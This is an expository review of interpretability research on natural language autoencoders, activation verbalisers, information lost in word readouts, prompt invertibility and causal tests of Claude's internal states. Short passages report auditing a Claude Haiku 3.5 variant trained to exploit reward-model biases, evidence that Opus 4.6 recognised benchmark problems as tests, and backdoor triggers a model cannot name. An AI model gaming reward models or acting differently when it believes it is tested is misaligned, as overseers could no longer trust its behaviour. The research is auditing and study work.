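The words in an NLA description seem to carry their ordinary meaning, but many of the description's claims are false. The rabbit description included the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which isn't in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, uses this line as an example of hallucination and recommends reading descriptions for their themes.

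As training went on, the Claude NLAs did better on tests of what a reader could learn from their descriptions, but some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the Opus NLA improved from 83% to 86%. The rate of false claims about the input stayed about the same, and the writing got worse.

General claims are more reliable than specific ones. In Anthropic's figures for the Opus NLA, cited in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), 64% of claims about themes were plausible given the text, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. The errors are often close to the truth. One description of a text about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the text didn't mention by that name. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring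 tokens are also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give them more weight.

NLAs for open models seem to do worse. Lek and colleagues had a language model check the claims made by four NLAs that Anthropic released, and it judged 76% to 93% of them unsupported or contradicted by the text. But a separate judge could use descriptions from the same NLAs to pick the real continuation of a text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description called him Kristopher Ellis, then gave his last name as "Scott Gellell" and his full name as "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but the last two contain recognisable bits of "Grizzell".

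An unsupported claim isn't always false. At the line break in the couplet, "rabbit" wasn't in the text yet, so a strict judge would mark a correct report of the plan as unsupported. But this doesn't account for the invented names and quotations. Training doesn't seem to fix the problem. In Lek and colleagues' training runs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. Zhang and Turner saw the share of plausible claims fall from 21% to 7.6% in an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. These results are worse than Claude's, where the rate stayed flat, but it isn't clear why, because the models, texts and judges all differ.

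### How a false description can score well

False claims don't help the reconstructor, so training might be expected to remove them. Zhang and Turner spoiled the warm start in several ways to see what training would remove. They first had Claude end every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps. It was the same for every hidden state, so it took up space in a short description without helping to tell one state from another.

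They then asked Claude for descriptions that were related to the text but false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although a judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. A false claim can evidently help the reconstructor if it varies with the hidden state. The reconstructor might learn, for example, that a certain kind of false claim usually comes from a certain kind of text.

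Zhang and Turner's other explanation is that a little true content accounts for most of the FVE. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly. In an example about exercise equipment, the false-start NLA described the text as a passage about a book but correctly reported that it broke off at "exer". An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiments used one small model and 20,000 documents, and Claude NLAs may depend less on the last token, but the results are enough to show that a high FVE doesn't guarantee a true description.

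Šekrst and Geld make the same point in principle. Rebuilding a state requires only text that identifies it, and text can identify something without describing it correctly. For example, a library's shelf mark is enough to find the right book but contains hardly any information about the plot. They conclude that a good reconstruction cannot establish that a description is an explanation, and that researchers need a separate check, such as an intervention on the target.

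On average, the reconstructor responds differently to true and false claims, but its results for single claims are too noisy to rely on as a check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurts the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that false claims related to the text matter more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones.

In a harder test, Denamganaï gave the reconstructor two descriptions and checked which one produced a vector closer to the original state. When the other description came from a different conversation, the correct one produced the closer vector in all 320 comparisons. When the other description was the same except for one changed claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the unaltered one produced the closer vector only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 35 descriptions the standard error is 6.7 points, so the result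 could be due to chance.

However, the test assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues' judge rejected 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. If many of Denamganaï's original descriptions were also false, the reconstructor was often choosing between two false claims, and the 60.2% is weak evidence of whether it can recognise a true one. A test using claims verified against the conversation would be more informative.

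Lek and colleagues also identify information that the squared error can't reward even with a perfect reconstructor. Suppose that a hidden state is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that says "horizontal" rules out half of these. The reconstructor must still name one vector of length 1. If it guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 when it's right and 4 when the state is (−1, 0), for an average of 2. Without the description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description has halved the possibilities, but the verbaliser gets no reward for it. In general, the lowest average error for a description z is

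2 − 2 · ‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of the states that fit the description. Anything that leaves the length of this average unchanged leaves the best possible score unchanged too.

They propose an alternative called Flow-NLA. Its reconstructor receives the hidden state with noise added and uses the description to remove the noise. In the example, a noisy state might be equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the word "horizontal" would show which one was correct. On the three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness while making fewer unsupported claims. The share of unsupported claims fell from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B and from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, though most claims remained unsupported. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce hallucinations with preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs.

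### Whether a description reveals more than the input

Even a true description of a target model's internal states may be of little use if it only repeats the text the model was reading. Li and colleagues call information privileged if it can be learned from a model's internal states but not from its input or by prompting it. They argue that many tests of verbalisation can be passed without privileged information.

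A typical test gives a verbaliser the hidden states that the target produced while reading about the United States and asks for the country's currency. The verbaliser could infer from the states that the text mentions the United States and then supply "dollar" from its own memory, so a correct answer need not reveal anything that the target knows about currencies. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B with only the original text, and it averaged 64% across six sets of facts. A trained verbaliser of the kind that activation oracles build on also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%.

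The researchers then trained target models on biographies of invented people. When details such as country and favourite food matched the stereotypes associated with each name, the trained verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people before training the target, accuracy fell to 3%. With made-up names and made-up details, the verbaliser scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the answers. Its earlier correct answers were apparently guesses based on the names.

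When the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the target hadn't, it still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the topic. A faithful verbaliser would have found nothing in the target's states to report. Each topic had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses probably account for some of this, but 45% is hard to explain by guessing.

These experiments tested Patchscopes and one kind of trained verbaliser on 8-billion-parameter models, not NLAs. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track NLA training. They also found that NLAs quote the input, sometimes word for word. An NLA can't copy every text in full, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens long and many of the texts are longer.

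The best reply is to test whether an oracle can report information that isn't in the input. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to play Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The word was absent from the prompts, and the oracle had not been trained on states from such models. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles could also recover biographical facts that existed only in a target model's weights, which Li and colleagues' verbalisers had failed to do. The Taboo accuracy is poor for a practical tool, but it is much harder to explain as a summary of the prompt.

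*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a Taboo model's hidden state and the original model's. Subtracting one from the other should remove most of what comes from the input. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. But failing to find a word doesn't prove that it's absent, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts after fine-tuning.

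The most useful NLA finding so far came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, it replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

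This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some training examples were faulty, with the user's message translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. A summary of an English conversation wouldn't have pointed to Russian. The researchers also doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question.

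Li and colleagues' worry still partly applies, because the verbaliser is itself a version of Claude. If it had trained on the same faulty examples, it might have learned to infer from the same English prompts that the user speaks Russian. Its descriptions would then reveal a real problem in Claude's training without reading it from the hidden states. The paper says only that such NLAs typically start from early versions of Claude models, which doesn't establish whether this verbaliser trained on those examples.

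The same question arises in a test where an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained it to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA found this hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one found it less than 3% of the time. The NLA started as a copy of the strange model, so its weights already held some information about the motive. But when an NLA read a later layer, its descriptions mentioned specific biases and never reward models. This suggests that the descriptions depend on the hidden state as well as on the information in the verbaliser's weights.

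Claims about a model's beliefs are harder to check. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as tests. The figure was under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven tests the researchers tried. Šekrst and Geld agree that some hidden state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But that state might represent artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark, and more realistic prompts would reduce those too. The experiments can't establish whether Claude believes someone is testing it.

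### What the missing 20 to 40% means

The Claude NLAs have an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. This gap doesn't measure how much of a hidden state English can't express, because the verbaliser may omit something it could have described or run out of room, and the reconstructor may turn an accurate description into an inaccurate vector. The FVE was also still rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so part of the gap reflects how long the researchers trained. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Evidence for a limit of language would require the FVE to level off even with longer descriptions, larger models and more training.

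The 60% to 80% of variance that the NLAs explain also doesn't measure how much they describe correctly. Zhang and Turner's normal NLA for Qwen had a higher FVE than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6 (0.70 against 0.61), but far fewer of its claims were plausible. Among the Claude NLAs, the one for Opus had the lowest FVE but did best on four of the five tests of what its descriptions revealed, although differences between the models make this hard to interpret. Because variance isn't the same as information, the unexplained part could be mostly noise or could contain something the model depends on.

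Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think some of the information in a model's hidden states may be impossible for the model to put into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to name its own trigger even when researchers can detect it in the hidden states by other means. An NLA might also miss the trigger, since its verbaliser starts as a copy of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say this hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far, but they don't know how much it limits the method.

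## Is the information destroyed or only hard to read?

When a translation leaves something out, the information may be gone, or it may still be there in a form that is hard to read. For example, a list of a model's top ten words leaves out most of the token scores, and the full set can't be recovered from that list. The hidden states that a model computes from a prompt may still contain the prompt's exact wording, even though it is hard to read from them.

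### Counting bits

A common argument that words lose a great deal starts by counting bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and picking one item from a list of N takes at most log₂ N bits. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the most that one token can convey is

log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Llama 2 7B, takes up far more room if each number has 16 bits:

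4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

That is about 4,200 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a smaller state, and calls the difference a "bandwidth gap". The forecast AI 2027, in a passage quoted in *an idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, puts a token at 16.6 bits, about as many as one of the thousands of numbers in a residual stream.

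The figure for the token is a limit on information, while the state's figure only measures storage. The amount of information depends on how many different values were possible and how likely each one was. For example, a 65,536-bit file that always holds one of two pictures conveys at most one bit.

A model computes its hidden states from text, so there can't be more possible states than possible texts. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the state at the first position can have at most 50,257 values, so it conveys at most 15.6 bits about the text, even if it takes 65,536 bits to store. After the eleven tokens of the spider prompt, the limit is about 172 bits. Random text would have to be about 4,200 tokens long for the limit to reach 65,536 bits, and ordinary text would have to be longer because it is much more predictable.

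*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026), which compresses the output of an AI agent's tools into vectors, states the assumptions behind such comparisons. It gives the capacity of n tokens and of m vectors as

n · log₂ |V|  and  m · d_eff · log₂ B

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, d_eff is the number of effective coordinates in each vector, and B is the number of values one can tell apart in each coordinate. The second formula also assumes that every combination of values can occur. If a state had only 100 effective coordinates with four distinguishable values each, its capacity would be 200 bits, whatever its size in memory.

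People who use a word readout also see more than one token. An ordered list of ten tokens can carry at most about 156 bits, close to the limit for the whole spider prompt. Real lists convey much less because their words overlap in meaning, as "whale", "fish" and "ocean" did after Claude read "shark", so bit counts alone can't show how much a readout loses.

### Two states with the same ranking

A small example shows where the loss occurs. Suppose a model's hidden states have two numbers, and its vocabulary has three tokens with these rows in the unembedding matrix:

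A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1)

Each score is the inner product of a token's row with the state.

| State | Scores for A, B, C | Probabilities for A, B, C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, −3 | 0.7275, 0.2676, 0.0049 | A, B, C |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 0.8801, 0.1191, 0.0008 | A, B, C |

Someone who sees only the ranking can't tell these states apart. But someone who has the exact probabilities can recover both. Softmax makes each probability proportional to e raised to the token's score, so the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their scores. For a state (x, y), this gives

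log(p_A / p_B) = x − y

log(p_A / p_C) = 2x + y

In the first row of the table, these are 1 and 5. Their sum, 6, equals 3x, so x is 2 and y is 1. In the second row they are 2 and 7, so x is 3 and y is 1.

Dar and colleagues showed algebraically that a full-rank unembedding matrix allows the same recovery in a real model, apart from what softmax and normalisation remove. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so moving the state in a direction that raises every token's score equally doesn't change the probabilities. The example has no such direction. If its rows were (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2), the states (0, 1) and (5, 1) would produce the scores 0, 1, 2 and 5, 6, 7, and softmax would give them identical probabilities.

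Normalisation removes the state's length, so (2, 1) and (4, 2) would look the same. GPT-2's version also subtracts the average of the numbers. Losing the length is a small loss for a state of 4,096 numbers, but the length may carry some information. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that it mostly reflects how common a word is.

Keeping only the top of the list loses much more. Ten exact probabilities give ten equations for 4,096 unknowns, so an enormous range of states fits them. Rounding also loses information. To two decimal places, the states (2, 1) and (12, 11) both give probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00. Only the tiny probability of C distinguishes them, and a reader would normally ignore it. In a real model, rounding first hides differences along the directions that barely affect the scores.

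Tuned Lens' *tuned_lens.nn.unembed*, a documentation page for the tuned lens code, describes a function that works backwards from a list of probabilities, searching for the hidden state whose own probabilities come closest. It says the answer is generally only approximate, because the hidden state has fewer numbers than the list of scores computed from it, so the scores can't take every possible combination. This is a problem for a list that someone has made up or edited, but a list that came from a real state has at least one exact match, which is that state.

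*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, an essay on models that would pass vectors to themselves instead of text, describes ordinary text generation as losing information in two steps. The model first compresses its residual stream into a distribution over tokens, then samples one token from it. The algebra suggests that the first step can lose very little of the final hidden state, while the second loses nearly everything. In the example, the token A could have come from either state, or from any other, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

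### A proof that compares two kinds of entropy

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolutionary Continuous Discrete Diffusion*, try to quantify what sampling loses. They study diffusion language models, which start from noise and turn it into text over several steps. In the discrete kind, the model samples tokens at each step and starts the next step from those tokens alone. In the continuous kind, it passes on vectors. Zhou and colleagues offer this inequality for one step of the discrete kind:

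I(ℓ; x) ≤ H(x) ≤ log V < h(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the model's scores, x is the token it samples and V is the size of the vocabulary. I(ℓ; x) is mutual information, or how much information the token carries about the scores. H(x) is Shannon entropy, the average amount of information in the choice of token. The first two inequalities are correct, and they give the same limit of 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of GPT-2's size.

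The last one doesn't hold in general. The quantity h(ℓ) is differential entropy, which applies a similar formula to continuous values but doesn't count bits as discrete entropy does. If a value is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w, its differential entropy is log₂ w. A width of 8 gives 3 bits, but a width of one half gives −1 bit, and discrete entropy is never negative. The result also depends on the units. Measuring the first interval in units a thousand times larger gives a width of 0.008 and an entropy of about −7 bits, even though the value could reveal just as much as before.

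Conklin and colleagues avoid differential entropy and instead sort hidden states into discrete categories. In an appendix, they explain that differential entropy has no lower bound and changes under linear transformations, and they cite the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the point that it isn't the true continuous counterpart of Shannon entropy.

Zhou and colleagues argue in their proof that h(ℓ) can be arbitrarily large, so log V doesn't limit it. But it isn't always larger than log V. With a vocabulary of four tokens, log₂ V is 2 bits. If the four scores vary independently and uniformly over intervals of width 0.1, their differential entropy is 4 · log₂ 0.1, or about −13 bits.

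The lemma also assumes that the scores vary continuously, which doesn't fit the discrete models well. As the paper notes, the input to such a model always comes from a finite set. The scores at a fixed step can therefore take only finitely many values, which makes differential entropy an unsuitable measure of them.

The broader conclusion is still right, because a sampled token does lose information about the scores behind it. The two states that can both produce A show this without any entropy calculation. Rounding the scores and using Shannon entropy throughout would allow a fair comparison, and the proof mentions rounded scores. But if the scores are truly continuous, halving the rounding step adds about one bit for each independent number, so the size of the supposed loss would depend largely on the chosen precision. Zhou and colleagues also concede that the real gap in what the two kinds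 of model can express "may be small". Whether vectors help a model reason is a separate question that needs experiments.

### Recovering the prompt

The strongest evidence that the information is only hard to read seems to be a theorem about prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. In principle, then, someone with the model and that one state could work out the exact prompt.

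The theorem covers only the vectors that come from actual token sequences, and there are finitely many of those up to a given length. It can therefore hold even though many parts of a language model, such as normalisation, map some different inputs to the same output.

The proof fixes two prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights θ:

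D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

For the usual components, D is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. D isn't zero everywhere, because some weights separate the prompts, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making the two states equal. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't move a region of weights with volume into the set where D is zero.

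They also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from four datasets, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states, and found none closer than their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. For the ten prompts with the closest states, they added every possible next token, compared the resulting states, and again found no collisions.

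Some readers took the title to mean that a model never gives two prompts the same answer. According to *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a commentary that borrows the paper's title, thousands of people posted ChatGPT screenshots to "disprove" it. But the theorem is about hidden states, and different prompts can still produce the same answer. The commentary accepts the proof but finds the tests less impressive, because the threshold is somewhat arbitrary and nobody can try all prompts. It also argues that the result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model maps finitely many texts into a vast continuous space, and it would be stranger if two of them landed on the same point.

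Real computers, however, can represent only a finite number of states rather than a continuous space. A state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers has at most 2^65,536 possible values. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more texts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. The model accepts texts many times longer than that, so some of them must share a last-token state. Nearly all texts this long are gibberish, so a search would be very unlikely to find a matching pair. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to show that a model with limited precision can produce only finitely many different texts from prompts of a given length.

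von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested how much precision matters in Llama 3 and Qwen models. There were no collisions at full precision or when he rounded the hidden states to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits there were a few, mostly in the deeper layers. The prompts that were hardest to separate also got relatively closer together as they got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but rounding a model's weights isn't the same as rounding its states.

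Even when only one text fits a state, finding that text can still be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, requires the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and searches for the second, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

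When all the states are available, only one new token has to be recovered from each. Recovering a whole prompt from the last state alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a more practical standard, counting a model as invertible if someone can find a way to invert it. By that standard, SIPIT succeeds with a full set of states, but recovery from a single state is so far possible only in theory.

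### A perfect translation that explains nothing

The theorem is about recovering the text from the state. Going from the text to the state needs no theorem, because anyone with the model's weights can run the model on a prompt and compute every hidden state, apart from small rounding differences. The prompt is therefore a practically lossless translation, in existing tokens, of all the states it produces. The states can be reconstructed more accurately from the prompt than from the best written descriptions. If an NLA's verbaliser could copy out the full prompt and its reconstructor ran the target model on it, the NLA's FVE would be almost exactly 1.

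Yet the prompt is an extreme case of Šekrst and Geld's point that text can identify a state without explaining it. "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" determines every number in the middle layers, but it doesn't show whether the model has already identified a spider. The word "spider" in a readout adds no information, in Shannon's sense, for someone who already has the prompt, the weights and unlimited time. It is useful because it saves them from having to work out what the model computed. A translation that people can use may therefore reconstruct the state much less accurately than one they can't. (This applies only to states that the model produces by itself. After a researcher edits a state, there may be no prompt that matches it.)

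Nikolaou and colleagues claim that when researchers fail to find information in the states, it is still there. At full precision, that is fair for information about the input. But two states can differ by an amount large enough to identify the prompt and too small to noticeably affect the later layers.

*Learning is Forgetting*, by Conklin and colleagues, describes training as lossy compression. This is compatible with the theorem, because the two studies measure different things. Conklin and colleagues assign each state to 100 random reference points according to its direction, with more weight on the nearer ones, and compute the Shannon entropy of the result, which is at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per layer. In OLMo 2 7B, an open model, the states first became more informative about the text that followed, and later in training they lost information about the input. Different inputs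 became harder to tell apart at this coarse resolution, but the theorem counts any difference, however small.

### Discrete codes and borrowed vocabularies

A word readout replaces continuous numbers with discrete symbols and takes those symbols from a list made for another purpose. GPT-2's tokens, for example, come from a procedure for writing text compactly. Either step could cause the information loss, so it helps to look at codes that a model learns for its own states.

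*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to a model that handles text and images. To look something up in the memory, the model multiplies a hidden state by a learned matrix, records only whether each resulting number is positive, and groups these yes-or-no values into 128 codes of 4 bits each. The codes don't correspond to words or vocabulary tokens.

The researchers checked how much meaning the codes kept, using 10,000 photographs and a model with 2 billion parameters. For each state from a new image, they found the ten most similar states from other images by comparing codes alone, and used them to predict which objects were present. They did the same with the original hidden states, and with a baseline that knew only things like the image's source and the position within it. The share of meaning that the codes kept was

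(score with codes − baseline) / (score with hidden states − baseline)

In the first of the two layers, predicting what was in one part of the image scored 0.397 with codes, 0.470 with hidden states and 0.008 at baseline, so the codes kept 84%. Across both layers and three kinds of prediction, the share ranged from 66% to 84%, and the lower figures all came from the deeper layer.

Turning a state into discrete symbols therefore doesn't have to destroy most of its readable meaning. But 128 codes of 4 bits hold 512 bits, about as much as 33 GPT-2 tokens and far more than a single word. The test also covered only things in photographs that already have names, such as people and giraffes, so it can't show whether the codes kept anything that words would miss.

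The codes aren't easy to read, either. One code raised the probability of a giraffe from 2% to 22%, so it was strongly associated with giraffes but was a poor definition of "giraffe". Adding up what each code suggested separately kept only 32% to 55% of the meaning, so much of the meaning was in how the codes combined. A person would need a large set of labelled examples to interpret the codes.

Robot control gives a cleaner comparison, because researchers trained the same kind of discrete code for two different purposes. Some robot models convert movements into tokens so that a language model can predict them. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, asked whether these tokens preserve the difference between verbs such as "push" and "sweep". They used 27,271 recordings of a robot arm with written instructions, covering 17 verbs, and trained classifiers to guess the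 verb from the movement. They estimated the information about the verb as

I(verb; movement) = H(verb) − H(verb | movement)

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains after the classifier has seen the movement. The original, continuous movements gave 1.26 bits. Three common ways of making tokens all gave less, and generally lost more as they compressed the movements further. One of them, FAST, uses byte-pair encoding, the same compression method that produced GPT-2's vocabulary. None of the three takes language into account. They aim to represent movements accurately or compactly, and a small difference in movement can matter a great deal to the choice of verb.

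The researchers then trained a new tokeniser, SALT, with the same basic design as one of the three. The only major change was an extra training goal, which required a separate language model to work out the written instruction from the codes. SALT's tokens were just as discrete, but they closed the gap in verb information at every level of compression. Robots using SALT succeeded 72% of the time in simulated tasks, compared with 43% for the version without the language goal and 31% for FAST.

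These estimates depend on what a classifier can learn, so a lower figure may mean that the verb was harder to read from the tokens rather than entirely missing. SALT's advantage is still good evidence that the loss came mainly from what the other tokenisers were trained to preserve, rather than from the use of discrete symbols. The results are about robot movements, so they don't show how much of a language model's hidden state its vocabulary misses. They suggest that a better set of symbols could reduce the loss if researchers know which distinctions to preserve. SALT was trained using written instructions, but nobody has comparable correct labels for the middle layers of a language model.

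## Does the model use what the word readout leaves out?

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model does, so to find out whether a model uses what a word readout omits, researchers have to change the omitted part and see whether the output changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude and found that when it has to name a concept or use it in an unspoken step of reasoning, the small part of the state linked to words has most of the effect. But Claude also uses information outside that part, especially for routine work such as keeping lines the right length.

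### Splitting a concept in two

The researchers started from the concept vectors that they had built, without using the Jacobian lens, from Claude's states just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept. They split each vector c into two parts:

c = c_J + c_R

The J-space component, c_J, is a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and accounts for a median of only 6–7% of the variance. The remainder is c_R.

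To test verbal report, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. When it chose soccer, they replaced soccer in its internal states with a sport it was unlikely to name, such as rugby. With ordinary J-lens vectors, the new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then repeated the test with each part of the concept vectors separately, rescaling every change to the same size. Swapping the J-space components succeeded in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainders succeeded in 5%.

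A test of introspection gave a similar result. Researchers told Claude that it might contain an implanted thought and asked it to report anything it detected. They also added a concept's vector to the states at the user's message. Adding the J-lens vector for "lightning" made Claude report lightning, but only at the point in its reply where it named the thought. J-space components produced reports nearly as often as J-lens vectors, while remainders produced few, even at several times the strength.

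Two-hop reasoning goes through a middle step, such as China, that the model never has to say. For each middle step, the researchers averaged Claude's states over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They then subtracted the average for all the middle steps and split the result, this time with 25 J-lens vectors, which usually accounted for 10–15% of the variance.

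| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-hop reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The two-hop column covers 90 prompts and uses a stricter standard, since the answer that fits the new concept had to rank first.

### What holding the coordinates fixed rules out

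The 28% for two-hop reasoning may mean that Claude can reason directly from the remainder, but the remainder could also work indirectly. If it points towards France, a later layer might use it to write France into the J-space, and the reasoning would then continue from there.

To check, the researchers recorded the concept's J-space coordinates during a normal run. They then swapped the remainder but kept resetting those coordinates to their recorded values. This blocked the indirect route through the J-space and left any direct route open. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

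However, holding the coordinates fixed blocks that route and also makes the J-space conflict with the remainder. In a normal run on a prompt about China, the J-space already contains "China", so resetting the coordinates keeps "China" in place while the remainder points to France. The low success rate might only show that Claude follows the J-space when the two conflict. Claude might still be able to use the remainder when they agree.

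This objection applies less to the introspection test, because the added concept is mostly absent from a normal run. Holding the concept's J-space coordinates at their usual values therefore keeps it out of the J-space without strengthening a competing concept. The remainder's effect fell nearly to zero in this test too, so the indirect explanation is more convincing for verbal report than for reasoning.

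Rescaling also complicates the comparison in the report tests. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about 25% (√0.065) of the full vector's length, while the remainder has about 97% (√0.935). Making them equally long therefore makes the J-space component almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it is in Claude's own concept vector. This fairly compares the effects of two directions of equal size, but it doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size. Still, remainders had little effect on introspective reports even when they were several times stronger, so rescaling can't explain the whole difference.

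### Why a small share of the variance can matter so much

Variance measures how much a part of the state changes from one input to another. Causal importance depends on what the later layers do with those changes. For a small change δ to the state, the effect on an output score s is roughly

change in s ≈ g · δ

where g is the gradient, which gives the score's sensitivity to each number in the state. The variance doesn't appear in this formula.

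Suppose a state has two independent numbers, x with a standard deviation of 10 and y with a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so y accounts for about 1% of the total variance. If the next layer computes 5y, its output depends only on y. Making x ten times larger and dividing any weights applied to it by ten would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, apart from any effects of normalisation, but would reduce y's share of the variance to about 0.01%.

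Something similar may be happening in Claude, since its middle feed-forward layers respond about ten times as strongly to J-lens vectors as to random directions. So although at least nine-tenths of the variance lies outside the J-space, a word readout doesn't necessarily miss nine-tenths of what matters. The variance outside the J-space could still matter, though.

### Writing Spanish without relying on "Spanish"

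In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They then swapped the J-lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language, such as "Spanish" with "French", on the question's tokens.

After the swap, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, Claude's reports of the language and inferences from it matched the swapped-in language on nearly every trial, while its performance on the other two tasks hardly changed.

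The language's name appeared in the readout about equally often in all four tasks. When Claude was writing Spanish, it apparently wasn't using the word "Spanish" that appeared there to do so. A readout can therefore include a word that the model isn't using for its current task, as well as omit something that it is using.

What Claude relied on instead is less clear. The researchers changed only the question's tokens, so Claude could still use attention to read from the passage, where the states may contain "Spanish" in their own J-space components. The experiment shows that fluent continuation doesn't depend on that word at the question's tokens, but not that it avoids the J-space altogether.

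### Counts, grammar and sums

The line-breaking experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made the swap at every position. Claude still broke lines at about the right column, although the readout contained almost no numbers unless the question required the count.

The swap didn't move the line breaks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the state contains hardly any of "forty-six" or "sixty-six", there is almost nothing to swap. The better evidence is that Claude kept track of the line's length without any visible number. Some other word, such as "long", could have carried a rough count, but Claude would need a fairly precise one to put the break in the right place.

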